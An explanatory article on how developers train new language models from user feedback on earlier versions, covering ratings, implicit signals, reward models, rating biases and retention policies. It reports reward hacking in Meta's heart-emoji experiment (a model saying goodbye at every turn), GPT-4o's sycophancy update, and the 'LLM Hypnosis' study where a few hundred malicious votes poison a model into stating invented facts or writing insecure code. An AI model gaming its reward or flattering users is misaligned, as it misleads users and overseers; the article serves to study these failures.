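# Training new language models on user feedback to earlier versions

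## How ratings of one model reach the next

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants record how people react to the replies, and several use those records to train later versions. These products run on language models, programs that produce text piece by piece according to probabilities learned from existing text. Developers first train a model on a very large body of writing (pre-training), then adjust its behaviour with smaller, more selective data (post-training). They use user reactions mostly in post-training. These reactions, called deployment feedback, can be deliberate, such as a click on a thumbs-up button, or can be behaviour from which the developer infers approval, such as a programmer keeping a suggested edit.

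Developers want this data partly because the usual alternative is paid annotators. In the Meta paper *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that experts who follow written guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. But feedback from deployment is about text that an older model wrote. Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, gets four paragraphs on bacteria before the answer, and clicks thumbs-down. The next version may answer in one line, which nobody has rated. The click also doesn't show whether the user disliked the length, the tone or the answer itself.

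Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. For the rice question, one policy might produce a long reply nine times in ten and a short one otherwise. The logging policy is the version whose replies users saw, here the long-winded one. A new answer about rice from the model now in training is on-policy data, while the stored four paragraphs are off-policy data because a different model wrote them.

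### Early history

The practice is older than ChatGPT. *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimated from the conversation how satisfied its partner was. When the estimate was high, the person's own message became an example for the bot to imitate. When it was low, the bot apologised, asked what it should have said, and stored the answer for the next periodic retraining. The partners in that study were crowdworkers. In August 2022, Meta released BlenderBot 3, a chatbot on a public website for adults in the United States. Users could rate its replies with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and choose a reason for a thumbs-down from a menu. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a plan to retrain it in successive large batches, with no learning during the conversations themselves. *Improving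 Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the deployment yielded more than 155,000 pieces of feedback, and that evaluators judged 94.4% of the successor's replies good, against 85.3% for the original. The successor was also trained on crowdworkers' labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to user feedback alone. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, using prompts that customers had sent to earlier versions. Paid contractors, rather than the customers, judged the replies.

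### From a click to a release

A rating like the thumbs-down on the rice answer can give the developer the whole conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, which covers its commercial products, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years when a user clicks either thumb, and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. A stored rating can outlast the model it was given to. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and, according to its *Model release notes*, retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

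Developers then filter the data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* mentions removing duplicates and filtering to reduce personal information. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also capped each user at 200 prompts, which stops a few heavy users from dominating the data. Ratings need a further check because some people give them in bad faith. Shuster and colleagues summarise experiments on a benchmark that mixes helpful users with trolls. With 50% trolls, ordinary training left the model with a 31% error rate, and removing both suspicious users and suspicious individual examples reduced it to 12%. Filtering by user worked better than filtering by single message, since a person who mislabels one reply tends to mislabel others.

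OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the clearest account of what happens to the feedback records that are kept. The company published it after withdrawing an April 2025 update that had made GPT-4o noticeably prone to flatter and validate its users. An update starts from a pre-trained model. OpenAI first trains it to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, in a step called supervised fine-tuning. In the next step, reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, each reply gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. If short answers keep scoring higher than long ones, for example, the model's answers get shorter.

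The reward score combines several signals. According to OpenAI, these include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Reinforcement learning scores replies that the model has just written, which no user has rated. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, on past judgements so that it can score new replies. After enough thumbs-downs on rambling answers about rice, it should give a low score to a rambling answer about pasta. OpenAI's post does not describe this step, but Han and colleagues do. They trained a model on a million examples to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart emoji, and used it alongside separate reward models for helpfulness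 and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three candidate models. OpenAI's post gives no such figures. These weights matter because the same thumbs-downs can change a model a lot or very little, depending on the other signals used in training.

OpenAI then tests the candidate. In offline evaluations, the candidate answers fixed sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Experts also spend time talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release; at the time of the post they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. If the candidate passes, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to one of two versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, preferences between replies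 shown side by side, and usage patterns. Users' ratings therefore help both to train the model and to test it, so a fault that users like can pass both stages.

After launch, the new model produces the responses that users rate for the next round of training. GPT-4o went through five major updates in its first year in ChatGPT.

### The training objective

A model that trains against a reward model alone tends to drift towards replies whose scores are high only because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore charge the model for changing too much. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, and *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) both state the goal as expected reward minus such a charge:

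$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is a reply, $\pi$ is the model in training and $r$ is the score. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning starts. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is the average of the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the replies that the new model writes. The divergence is zero if the model has not changed. A reply that has become ten times as likely enters the average as about 2.3, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. In practice, training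 usually gives the reward once, at the end of the reply, but applies the penalty at every token (a word or piece of a word).

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact solution to this problem. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model gives a long answer about rice 90% of the time and a short one 10%, and the reward model scores the short one a single point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the short answer rises to about 23%. With the same ratings but a weaker penalty for departing from the reference model, $\beta = 0.2$, it rises to about 94%.

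Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. The second reason assumes that the reference model writes text similar to what people rated. This holds in the standard procedure they describe, where the fine-tuned model serves as the reference and also writes the replies that annotators judge. It may not hold when the ratings come from a product, because the model that wrote the rated replies may be several updates older than the reference. A small KL penalty then doesn't guarantee that users have rated text similar to the new model's.

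### Pairs and single ratings

Annotators usually compare. They see two or more replies to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers turn the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{first reply preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores of the first and second reply to the same prompt, and the left side is the probability that a person prefers the first. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73% and a lead of two points about 88%. To train the reward model, developers adjust its scores until the formula assigns high probability to the choices people made. Comparisons are fairly easy to collect in bulk because people can rank several replies at once. Ouyang and colleagues showed their contractors between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine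 contains 36 pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding ten points to the score of every possible answer to the rice question would leave the predictions unchanged. This is useful because effects that come from the question or the person cancel out. An annotator in a bad mood, for example, still has to pick one of the two answers.

A chat product normally shows one reply, so a user who gets four paragraphs on bacteria can't compare them with a one-line answer. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) describes such logs as "bandit" feedback. The term comes from slot machines, where a gambler learns only what the chosen arm paid. A developer can't simply pair one user's thumbs-up with another's thumbs-down, because the two users usually asked different things. Products do sometimes show two replies side by side, as in OpenAI's A/B tests, but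 the user then has to read twice as much.

Single ratings therefore call for a reward model that predicts the chance of a click instead of the winner of a comparison. Comparing two replies to the same message cancels out differences in how readily people rate in each situation, but single ratings don't. People may rarely rate a factual answer about rice and often reward a warm goodbye, so the model has to separate these habits from the quality of the reply. The data is also sparse. Han and colleagues report that about 0.1% of the messages in Meta's assistant received a heart.

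### Three routes to the new model

Developers can use such a log to train a new model in three ways, which differ mainly in who writes the text the model learns from.

Developers can have the new model write replies and score them with a reward model trained on the old ratings. Han and colleagues do this, and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes Meta's repeated updates to a conversational model, uses a similar method. Meta's developers experimented with models that predict whether a user will give a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a written comment. At each update, they generate several candidate replies to recent user messages and train on the ones their preference models favour. The prompts and replies are new, but the scores are predictions, which become less reliable as the new model's writing moves away from what users rated.

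Alternatively, developers can train on the old replies themselves, imitating those that users liked and sometimes pushing down those they disliked. Each judgement then applies to the exact text a person saw. *Direct Preference Optimization* offers a way to do this without a separate reward model when the data comes in pairs. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) proves that fine-tuning on curated output from earlier versions is equivalent to a special case of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, if the old output is weighted to correct for the change of model. The reward is one for output people kept and zero for output they rejected. This reward is implicit, and the paper warns that it could clash with safety training.

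It is less clear whether old replies can help train a much better model. Shuster and colleagues raised this question in 2022 and had one encouraging result: feedback on models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) helped improve one with 175 billion. But the feedback used in the released version consisted of corrections to individual steps, such as a better search query. A better query is still better when a different model is trained on it, but the larger model learns much less from a thumbs-down on a mistake it would never make.

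The remaining route is to release the new model and collect ratings again. The log then describes text that the current model produces, at least until the next round of training changes it. The maker of the coding tool Cursor does this on a very short cycle. The survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) treats this repetition as normal practice, in which developers collect feedback, fit a reward model, optimise the policy, and begin again. But each round takes time, and with a public product it also means trying an unproven model on real users. Even with paid annotators, the data can lag behind the model. Ouyang and colleagues could have kept gathering comparisons on their newest policy, but most of their comparisons came from the earlier, supervised models.

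## What user feedback records and what it leaves out

Developers who train models on user feedback always start from a log, which holds only what the product's designers chose to record. It may include button clicks, what the user did next, or complaints that a program later finds in the conversation. All of these depend partly on the quality of the reply, but also on things such as the user's mood, the task and how much effort it takes to respond.

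### Ratings and reactions

When a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the developer receives the rating and the conversation around it. In the Playground, where business customers try out OpenAI's models, a thumbs-down can send OpenAI everything up to that point, including uploaded files. None of this includes the user's reason for the rating. A thumbs-up also doesn't show that the response was accurate, because someone who asks how long cooked rice keeps usually doesn't already know the answer.

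Emoji reactions take more effort, since users of Meta's assistant have to press and hold a reply and then pick a heart. Han and colleagues found that hearts cluster in a few kinds of conversation, such as personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI, and that people often use them to end a chat warmly. They also found that when a new user's first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. These are correlations between people, and someone who enjoys chatbots may both give hearts and come back, whatever the replies are like.

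Side-by-side choices record more. On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor asks a question and ranks the answers from two anonymous models. The log then contains one person's judgement of two replies to the same question, although both may be poor. Visitors also come to test models. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the site's logs, known as LMSYS-Chat-1M, with WildChat, a collection from people who shared their conversations in exchange for free access to GPT models. The Arena conversations were shorter and had more edge cases and ill-defined tasks.

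### What people do after a reply

Many products let users request another reply to the same message. *CharacterFlywheel* lists regenerated replies among the behaviours that Meta can observe. When a user regenerates a reply, the log holds two replies to one prompt, usually with no verdict on either. The user may have disliked the first, or may be writing a birthday poem and want several to choose from. A user who stops after the second may be satisfied or may have given up.

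Meta's developers also recorded whether the user sent another message within ten minutes, which they took as a sign of an engaging reply. That is plausible for a chat with a fictional character, but a user who asks the rice question is more likely to send another message after a confusing answer than after a good one.

Written comments can give the reason that a click leaves out, but developers usually turn them into a number before training. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, point out that comments are often mixed, emotional or uncertain. In their example, one critic finds a reply correct but redundant, and another finds a different reply compact but full of typos. Both comments might become a score of 0.8, although the replies need different fixes.

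A coding assistant can record whether a programmer accepts a suggested edit and whether the code is still there later. This gives the assistant's developer feedback even from programmers who never rate anything. An edit that survives may have passed a practical test, but it may also survive because nobody has run it yet, and a good edit disappears if the programmer drops the whole feature. Follow-up messages help the developer tell these cases apart. "That broke the login page" is a clear complaint about a particular change, while "Make it blue instead" may only mean that the programmer has had a new idea.

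Users can only react to what they know. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) showed how badly this can mislead training, using small language models and simulated users. Each night the system trained on the day's attempts that a separate judge model had accepted. In a customer-service test, the simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database, so it couldn't check whether the agent had done the task. The judge read only the customer's side and interpreted the reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. That percentage is specific to the simulation, but a programmer who keeps an edit with a hidden security hole is also approving work without knowing it is flawed.

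### Feedback in ordinary messages

People often correct a chatbot during a conversation, with a message like "no, I meant brown rice". Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted the feedback in users' messages into five kinds. Users repeat or rephrase the request, point out an error and correct it, point out an error without correcting it, ask for something the reply should have included, or express approval. One of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Of the 223 that were in English and not offensive, 77 contained feedback. There were 101 instances of feedback, of which 37 were rephrasings and only nine were positive.

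To do this at scale, the researchers gave a language model a conversation and the five definitions, and asked it to quote the words that contained feedback and name the kind. A script discarded any quotation that did not appear in the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, the model flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and missed over 40% of the real feedback. Many of the errors were debatable. One user asked a chatbot how it worked and then asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" The model treated this as a request for clarification, while the human annotator saw a new question. Applied to a million conversations, the method produced about 174,000 examples, roughly 15 negative for every positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues suggest this is because users get a better answer by correcting a chatbot but not by thanking it.

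Other researchers have used different definitions. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction, adapted from an earlier system that had derived its criteria from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or down. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages into negative, neutral and positive. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations.

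| Study | Source of conversations | How often feedback occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 30% of conversations |
| Shi and colleagues | WildChat | 12.8% of conversations with several turns |
| Peng and colleagues | WildChat | 18% of follow-up messages (17% negative, 1% positive) |
| Liu and colleagues | Both | More than half of user messages later in a conversation |

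The figures differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Two rows give a share of conversations and two give a share of messages. Liu and colleagues also count a request such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as negative feedback, because it implies that the first plot was incomplete. Peng and colleagues classify a message as neutral unless it explicitly expresses a view of the reply. The measured number of complaints can therefore rise or fall when a developer changes the definition, or the model that applies it, even if users behave exactly as before. Automatic detection also introduces errors. The best prompt that Liu and colleagues tried found only 36% of the feedback in the fully labelled conversations.

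A model can learn the wrong lesson even from correctly identified feedback. Some users complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues had a language model look for such complaints, and it corrected about 572 labels in a dataset of about 186,000 examples. They then trained a reward model with and without the corrections. On test questions where refusing was right, the corrected version preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the uncorrected version. But on harmless questions, where the helpful answer was right, the corrections lowered accuracy from 97% to 72%.

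Liu and colleagues found that some users thanked a model for answering requests it should have refused. They also found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were not noticeably more common before complaints than elsewhere. Complaints about refusals are therefore a small part of the log, but the experiment by Peng and colleagues suggests that a few hundred of them can change a reward model a great deal.

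A reasonable complaint may apply only to the person who made it. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the next person who asks for pasta may still want cheese. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give this example in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They used a language model to judge whether each piece of extracted feedback should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified 47.9% of the feedback that way. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the decisions in a sample.

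Researchers disagree about how useful the remaining feedback is. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the rewrites. They then compared the smaller models on two tests marked by language models. The rewrites that used the complaints led to better scores in three of four comparisons on a test of short questions, but worse scores in all four on a test of longer, harder questions.

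Don-Yehiya and colleagues responded in 2026 that such automatic judges are part of the problem. The team inserted errors into good replies and asked models to improve them, with and without feedback explaining the error. Feedback raised the share of errors repaired from 42.7% to 77.9% for a small model and from 86.3% to 95.6% for a larger one. With real complaints from chat logs, the rates rose from 26% to 53% and from 70% to 89%. The team then took the real cases in which only the version written with feedback had solved the problem, and asked a strong language model which version was better. It chose the version written with feedback in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the larger.

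The evidence from inserted errors is stronger, because the automatic check for a successful repair agreed well with human annotators on those errors but poorly on real complaints. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for inserted errors and 0.24 for real complaints. The results also concern repairs to single replies, while Liu and colleagues tested something harder, whether training on many repairs helps a model with other people's questions.

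### Missing ratings

Most replies get no feedback, so developers have to decide how to label them. Han and colleagues labelled every reply without a heart as 0, which gives a bad answer the same label as an excellent one whose reader never uses emoji.

Leaving out the silent users doesn't solve the problem, because people who rate are not a random sample. Suppose that a share $p$ of readers like a reply. Of those who like it, a fraction $a$ click thumbs-up, and of those who dislike it, a fraction $b$ click thumbs-down. The share of positive ratings in the log is then

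$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

If 90% of readers like a reply, but only 1% of them click a rating button while 10% of the unhappy readers do, then 47% of the ratings are positive. With ten times as many users, the share would still be 47%. If the next version ends its replies with a friendly line that makes satisfied readers three times as likely to click, the positive share rises to 73%, although the same people like the reply as before. The developer sees the ratings but not how likely each group is to click, and so can't tell this change from a real improvement.

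Peng and colleagues built pairs of training sets of equal size, one with ten times as many users as the other, and the set with more users consistently produced the better reward model. But collecting feedback from more users still doesn't show what users who give no feedback think.

The log also doesn't record how the same person would have rated a different reply, which statisticians call the counterfactual. Side-by-side choices provide this comparison for two replies at a time. Regeneration produces a second reply, but mainly when something about the first made the user ask for another. An A/B test compares averages for two groups, so it can show that one version gets more thumbs-up, but not which users would have preferred the other.

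### Four biases in Meta's ratings

Meta's developers had these problems with their user-signal models, which predict user reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* describes four biases that made the predictions misleading. It does not quantify the biases, but each has a clear mechanism.

Users often delay their feedback, leaving an early clarifying question unrated and clicking thumbs-up on the concrete answer that follows. A reward model trained on these clicks gives low scores to questions such as "Is the rice cooked or raw?" and high scores to long answers. A chatbot trained on those scores then learns to guess what the user means instead of asking, and may give a thorough answer about leftover rice to someone whose rice is uncooked.

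Ratings also cluster at goodbyes, when the chatbot thanks the user or wishes them good night. The user-signal model learns to associate compliments and farewells with approval. It may then score an explanation of a tax form higher if it ends with "It was lovely talking to you."

The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs by type of use, for example between romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings are positive for role-play and 50% for images, a user-signal model can predict most role-play ratings correctly just by recognising role-play. It will then score a dull romantic reply and a good one at about 0.9 each, so its scores won't help in choosing between them.

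A user's mood from earlier turns affects their feedback on later replies. A user who has just written "this is brilliant" is likely to approve of whatever comes next. The user-signal model learns to rely on that earlier message, so a mediocre reply to a happy user can score higher than a good reply to a frustrated one.

The last two biases largely cancel out when developers only rank several replies to the same message, as they do in paired comparisons. The preference for long answers and warm farewells remains, because it depends on the reply itself. Meta's developers decided not to use these models as direct targets for reinforcement learning, but they kept two of them, for thumbs-up and for continued conversation, as additional scores when selecting replies to train on.

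### Deliberate distortion

The trolls described earlier give wrong ratings in general, but a user can also vote dishonestly to teach a model something specific. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated the training of models with about 7 billion parameters on feedback that included an attacker's. The attacker had an ordinary account and could only write prompts and vote on replies. A few hundred malicious interactions could make a model state invented facts, repeat false financial news or write insecure code, even in contexts quite unlike the attacker's own. The model's general abilities hardly changed, so a developer could miss the damage in routine tests.

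These experiments show that votes can change what a model presents as fact, as well as its tone. They are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, because the researchers' training set for invented facts had only 2,000 examples, a tenth of them malicious, and companies filter their data before training. But a large log may offer less protection than it seems to. Hillel and colleagues cite research suggesting that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data. If so, limiting how much one account can contribute, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, is more useful than collecting more votes.

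### What companies keep and train on

As of August 2026, OpenAI may train on what individuals write in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex unless they opt out, and opting out applies only to new conversations. A parent or guardian may manage the setting on a linked teen account. Rating a response overrides the opt-out. OpenAI doesn't use business customers' data by default, and the Playground shows them a thumbs-down button when their organisation has enabled feedback sharing. These defaults affect whose reactions reach the training data. A student on a personal account contributes by default, even though a company's lawyers and engineers may use the same model all day and contribute nothing.

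Anthropic asks users of its consumer products whether it may train on their conversations. According to Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms*, it keeps new or resumed chats for five years if they agree and for 30 days if they don't. The five-year period also applies to any conversation a user has rated, so rating a reply extends retention even for someone who has refused training. Anthropic does not use incognito chats to improve its models, even when the training setting is on, and it leaves deleted conversations out of future training. It also keeps commercial customers' rated conversations for five years, and customers who send feedback give it permission to train on the chats concerned. The stored feedback excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user has copied their contents into the conversation.

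## Reward models trained on past ratings

Developers rely on reward models partly because training produces too many new replies for users to rate, while a reward model can score every one. Meta's heart-emoji experiments ran for roughly 10,000 training steps, with 128 examples per step and four candidate replies per example, or about five million replies in a day or two. Users could not have read them all in that time, and even if they had, only about 5,000 would have received a heart at the usual rate.

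Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They replace the final layer, which normally gives the probability of each possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. For their heart model, Han and colleagues started from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Its input was the reply, the user's latest message and up to ten earlier turns of conversation.

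### Fitting scores to reactions or to choices

To train a user-signal model, developers compare its prediction for a logged reply with what the user did. *CharacterFlywheel* gives the usual loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}} = -\big[\,s\log\sigma(u(x,y)) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(u(x,y)))\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the conversation, $y$ is the reply and $u$ is the raw score. The label $s$ is 1 if the user reacted and 0 otherwise. The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns the score into a probability. This loss is binary cross-entropy. If a reply received a heart, the loss is 0.69 if the model had predicted 50% and 4.6 if it had predicted 1%. Because confident mistakes raise the loss so much, the average loss is lowest when the model predicts how often the reaction happens.

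Preference models, which learn from annotators' comparisons, use a loss based on the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen reply scores two points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, a score of 3 may mean something different in one conversation than in another. Meta's developers had this problem when they tried to find difficult prompts by selecting those with the lowest average preference scores. Longer conversations scored systematically lower, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. The developers switched to selecting prompts for which the scores of several candidate replies varied most.

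Scores from the binary loss are probabilities that developers can compare across conversations. But a model trained on user signals can take the shortcut described earlier and just recognise the kind of conversation. Han and colleagues tested how much this reduces accuracy, using a public set of paired comparisons from Anthropic. They kept one reply at random from each pair and labelled it 1 if annotators had chosen it and 0 if they had rejected it. A model trained on these single replies was about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two replies than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

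This is good evidence that the binary loss can teach a model to rank replies. It is weaker evidence about product logs, because the annotators had judged every reply in the set, while most replies in a product get no reaction. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) represents the recorded reaction as $Y = Y^{*}\cdot T$, where $Y^{*}$ is 1 if the user liked the reply and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to react. The log therefore contains a 1 only when the user both liked the reply and was disposed to react.

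Suppose 90% of readers like a correct answer about leftover rice, and one in 1,000 of those gives it a heart, so it gets hearts 0.09% of the time. If 60% of readers like a warm goodbye, and one in 100 of those gives it a heart, the goodbye gets hearts 0.6% of the time. A user-signal model that has learned these rates perfectly from the log will score the goodbye nearly seven times as high, even though fewer readers like it. More data would not remove this gap, because it would only make both estimates more precise.

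Wang and colleagues train one predictor for liking and another for the tendency to react. For each reply without a reaction, their method estimates the probabilities that the user liked it but stayed silent, disliked it but would have reacted to a better reply, or disliked it and would not have reacted even to a better reply. It uses these probabilities as partial labels. They prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if the probabilities are correct. This is a strong assumption, because the log alone gives only the product of the approval rate and the reaction rate. If 0.09% of replies receive a heart, the approval rate could be 90% with a reaction rate of 0.1%, or 10% with a reaction rate of 0.9%. The experiments simulated reactions by hiding labels in three public datasets.

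Another approach uses predicted reactions to create paired data. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, trained a classifier on people's likes and dislikes, then had a Llama 3 model write four replies to each of about 130,000 user messages. For each message, they paired the replies with the highest and lowest predicted approval, and they trained a second reward model on those pairs. This restores the advantages of paired data, but the classifier supplied every label, so if it overrates farewells, the second model will too.

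### Predicting hearts

Han and colleagues chose hearts because they were common enough, clearly positive, and the most strongly linked with users coming back. The retention analysis controlled for how many messages a person sent and how often they generated images on their first day.

Only 0.1% of messages had hearts, so a random million examples would contain about 1,000 of them, and a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. The researchers therefore raised the share of hearts in the training set to 10%, or 100,000 examples. Collecting that many takes about 100 million messages at the normal rate.

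This changes what the predictions mean. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In real traffic the odds of a heart are 0.1 to 99.9, or 1 to 999. In the training set they are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. If the added hearts are a random sample of all hearts, every predicted probability $q$ has odds that are 111 times too high, and the corrected probability is

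$$p = \frac{q}{q + 111(1-q)}$$

A predicted 50% therefore corresponds to about 0.9% in real traffic, and a predicted 10% to 0.1%. The correction never changes which of two replies ranks higher, so it doesn't matter when a developer only wants to know which candidate is better.

Correcting the predictions can matter for averages, however. Suppose two models each answer two prompts, and the predictions are 50% and 50% for the first model and 90% and 5% for the second. The first has the higher average, 50% against 47.5%. After correction, the first averages 0.9% and the second about 3.8%, because one reply with a very high prediction counts as much as many ordinary ones. A developer who compares models by average score should correct the predictions first or check the averages against real behaviour.

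To check the predictions, Han and colleagues had ten earlier versions of Meta's chat model, none trained directly for hearts, answer the same 10,000 prompts, and averaged the predicted scores for each version. They compared these averages with the changes in how often users gave hearts, which Meta had measured when it tested each version on users. The correlation was 0.95, though with only ten versions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Even a correlation of 0.80 would help a company decide which candidates to test on the public.

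The scores were less reliable for individual replies. On 5,000 conversations from after the training period, the model ranked a random reply with a heart above a random reply without one 85% of the time. Errors on single replies can cancel out in an average over 10,000 replies. The researchers also found that the model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and that it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data with a small safety classifier barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to correct the problem. They recommend using the heart score to block releases only alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

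### Training for hearts

For the training experiment, Han and colleagues started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and used a method from *The Perfect Blend*. The model writes four replies to a prompt, a reward model picks the best one, and the model trains to imitate it, with a KL penalty to limit drift. Choosing the best of several replies is called rejection sampling, or best-of-N sampling.

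Each reward model had its own prompts. The helpfulness model scored replies to instructions and reasoning problems, the safety model scored replies to adversarial requests, and the heart model scored replies to messages from the live product. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Only the heart model scored the four replies to each live-product message, so the helpfulness reward could affect those replies only through what the language model learned from other prompts.

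Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate compared with weight 0 | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies on a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
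| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The 95% intervals run from about 1% to 19% for the smaller increase and from 19% to 37% for the larger. These intervals treat every message as independent, but the test randomised users rather than messages, and one user can send many messages. The real uncertainty is probably greater, which matters most for the smaller increase because its interval already starts near zero.

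Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as about 4% for the middle version and 16% for the last. Those percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness model learned from pairs, so its scores have no natural zero. The gap between the first and last versions, 0.25 points, is easier to interpret. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that annotators would prefer the version without the heart reward to the last version about 56% of the time, and to the middle version about 52% of the time.

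The most visible change was that replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. The increase in hearts was largest in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one high-scoring reply, the assistant answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day.

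The version with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye at every turn, especially when the user's messages were unclear. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward in a way the designers did not intend. It happened because people often give a heart to close a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one in the training data. The model could say goodbye without first having a good conversation.

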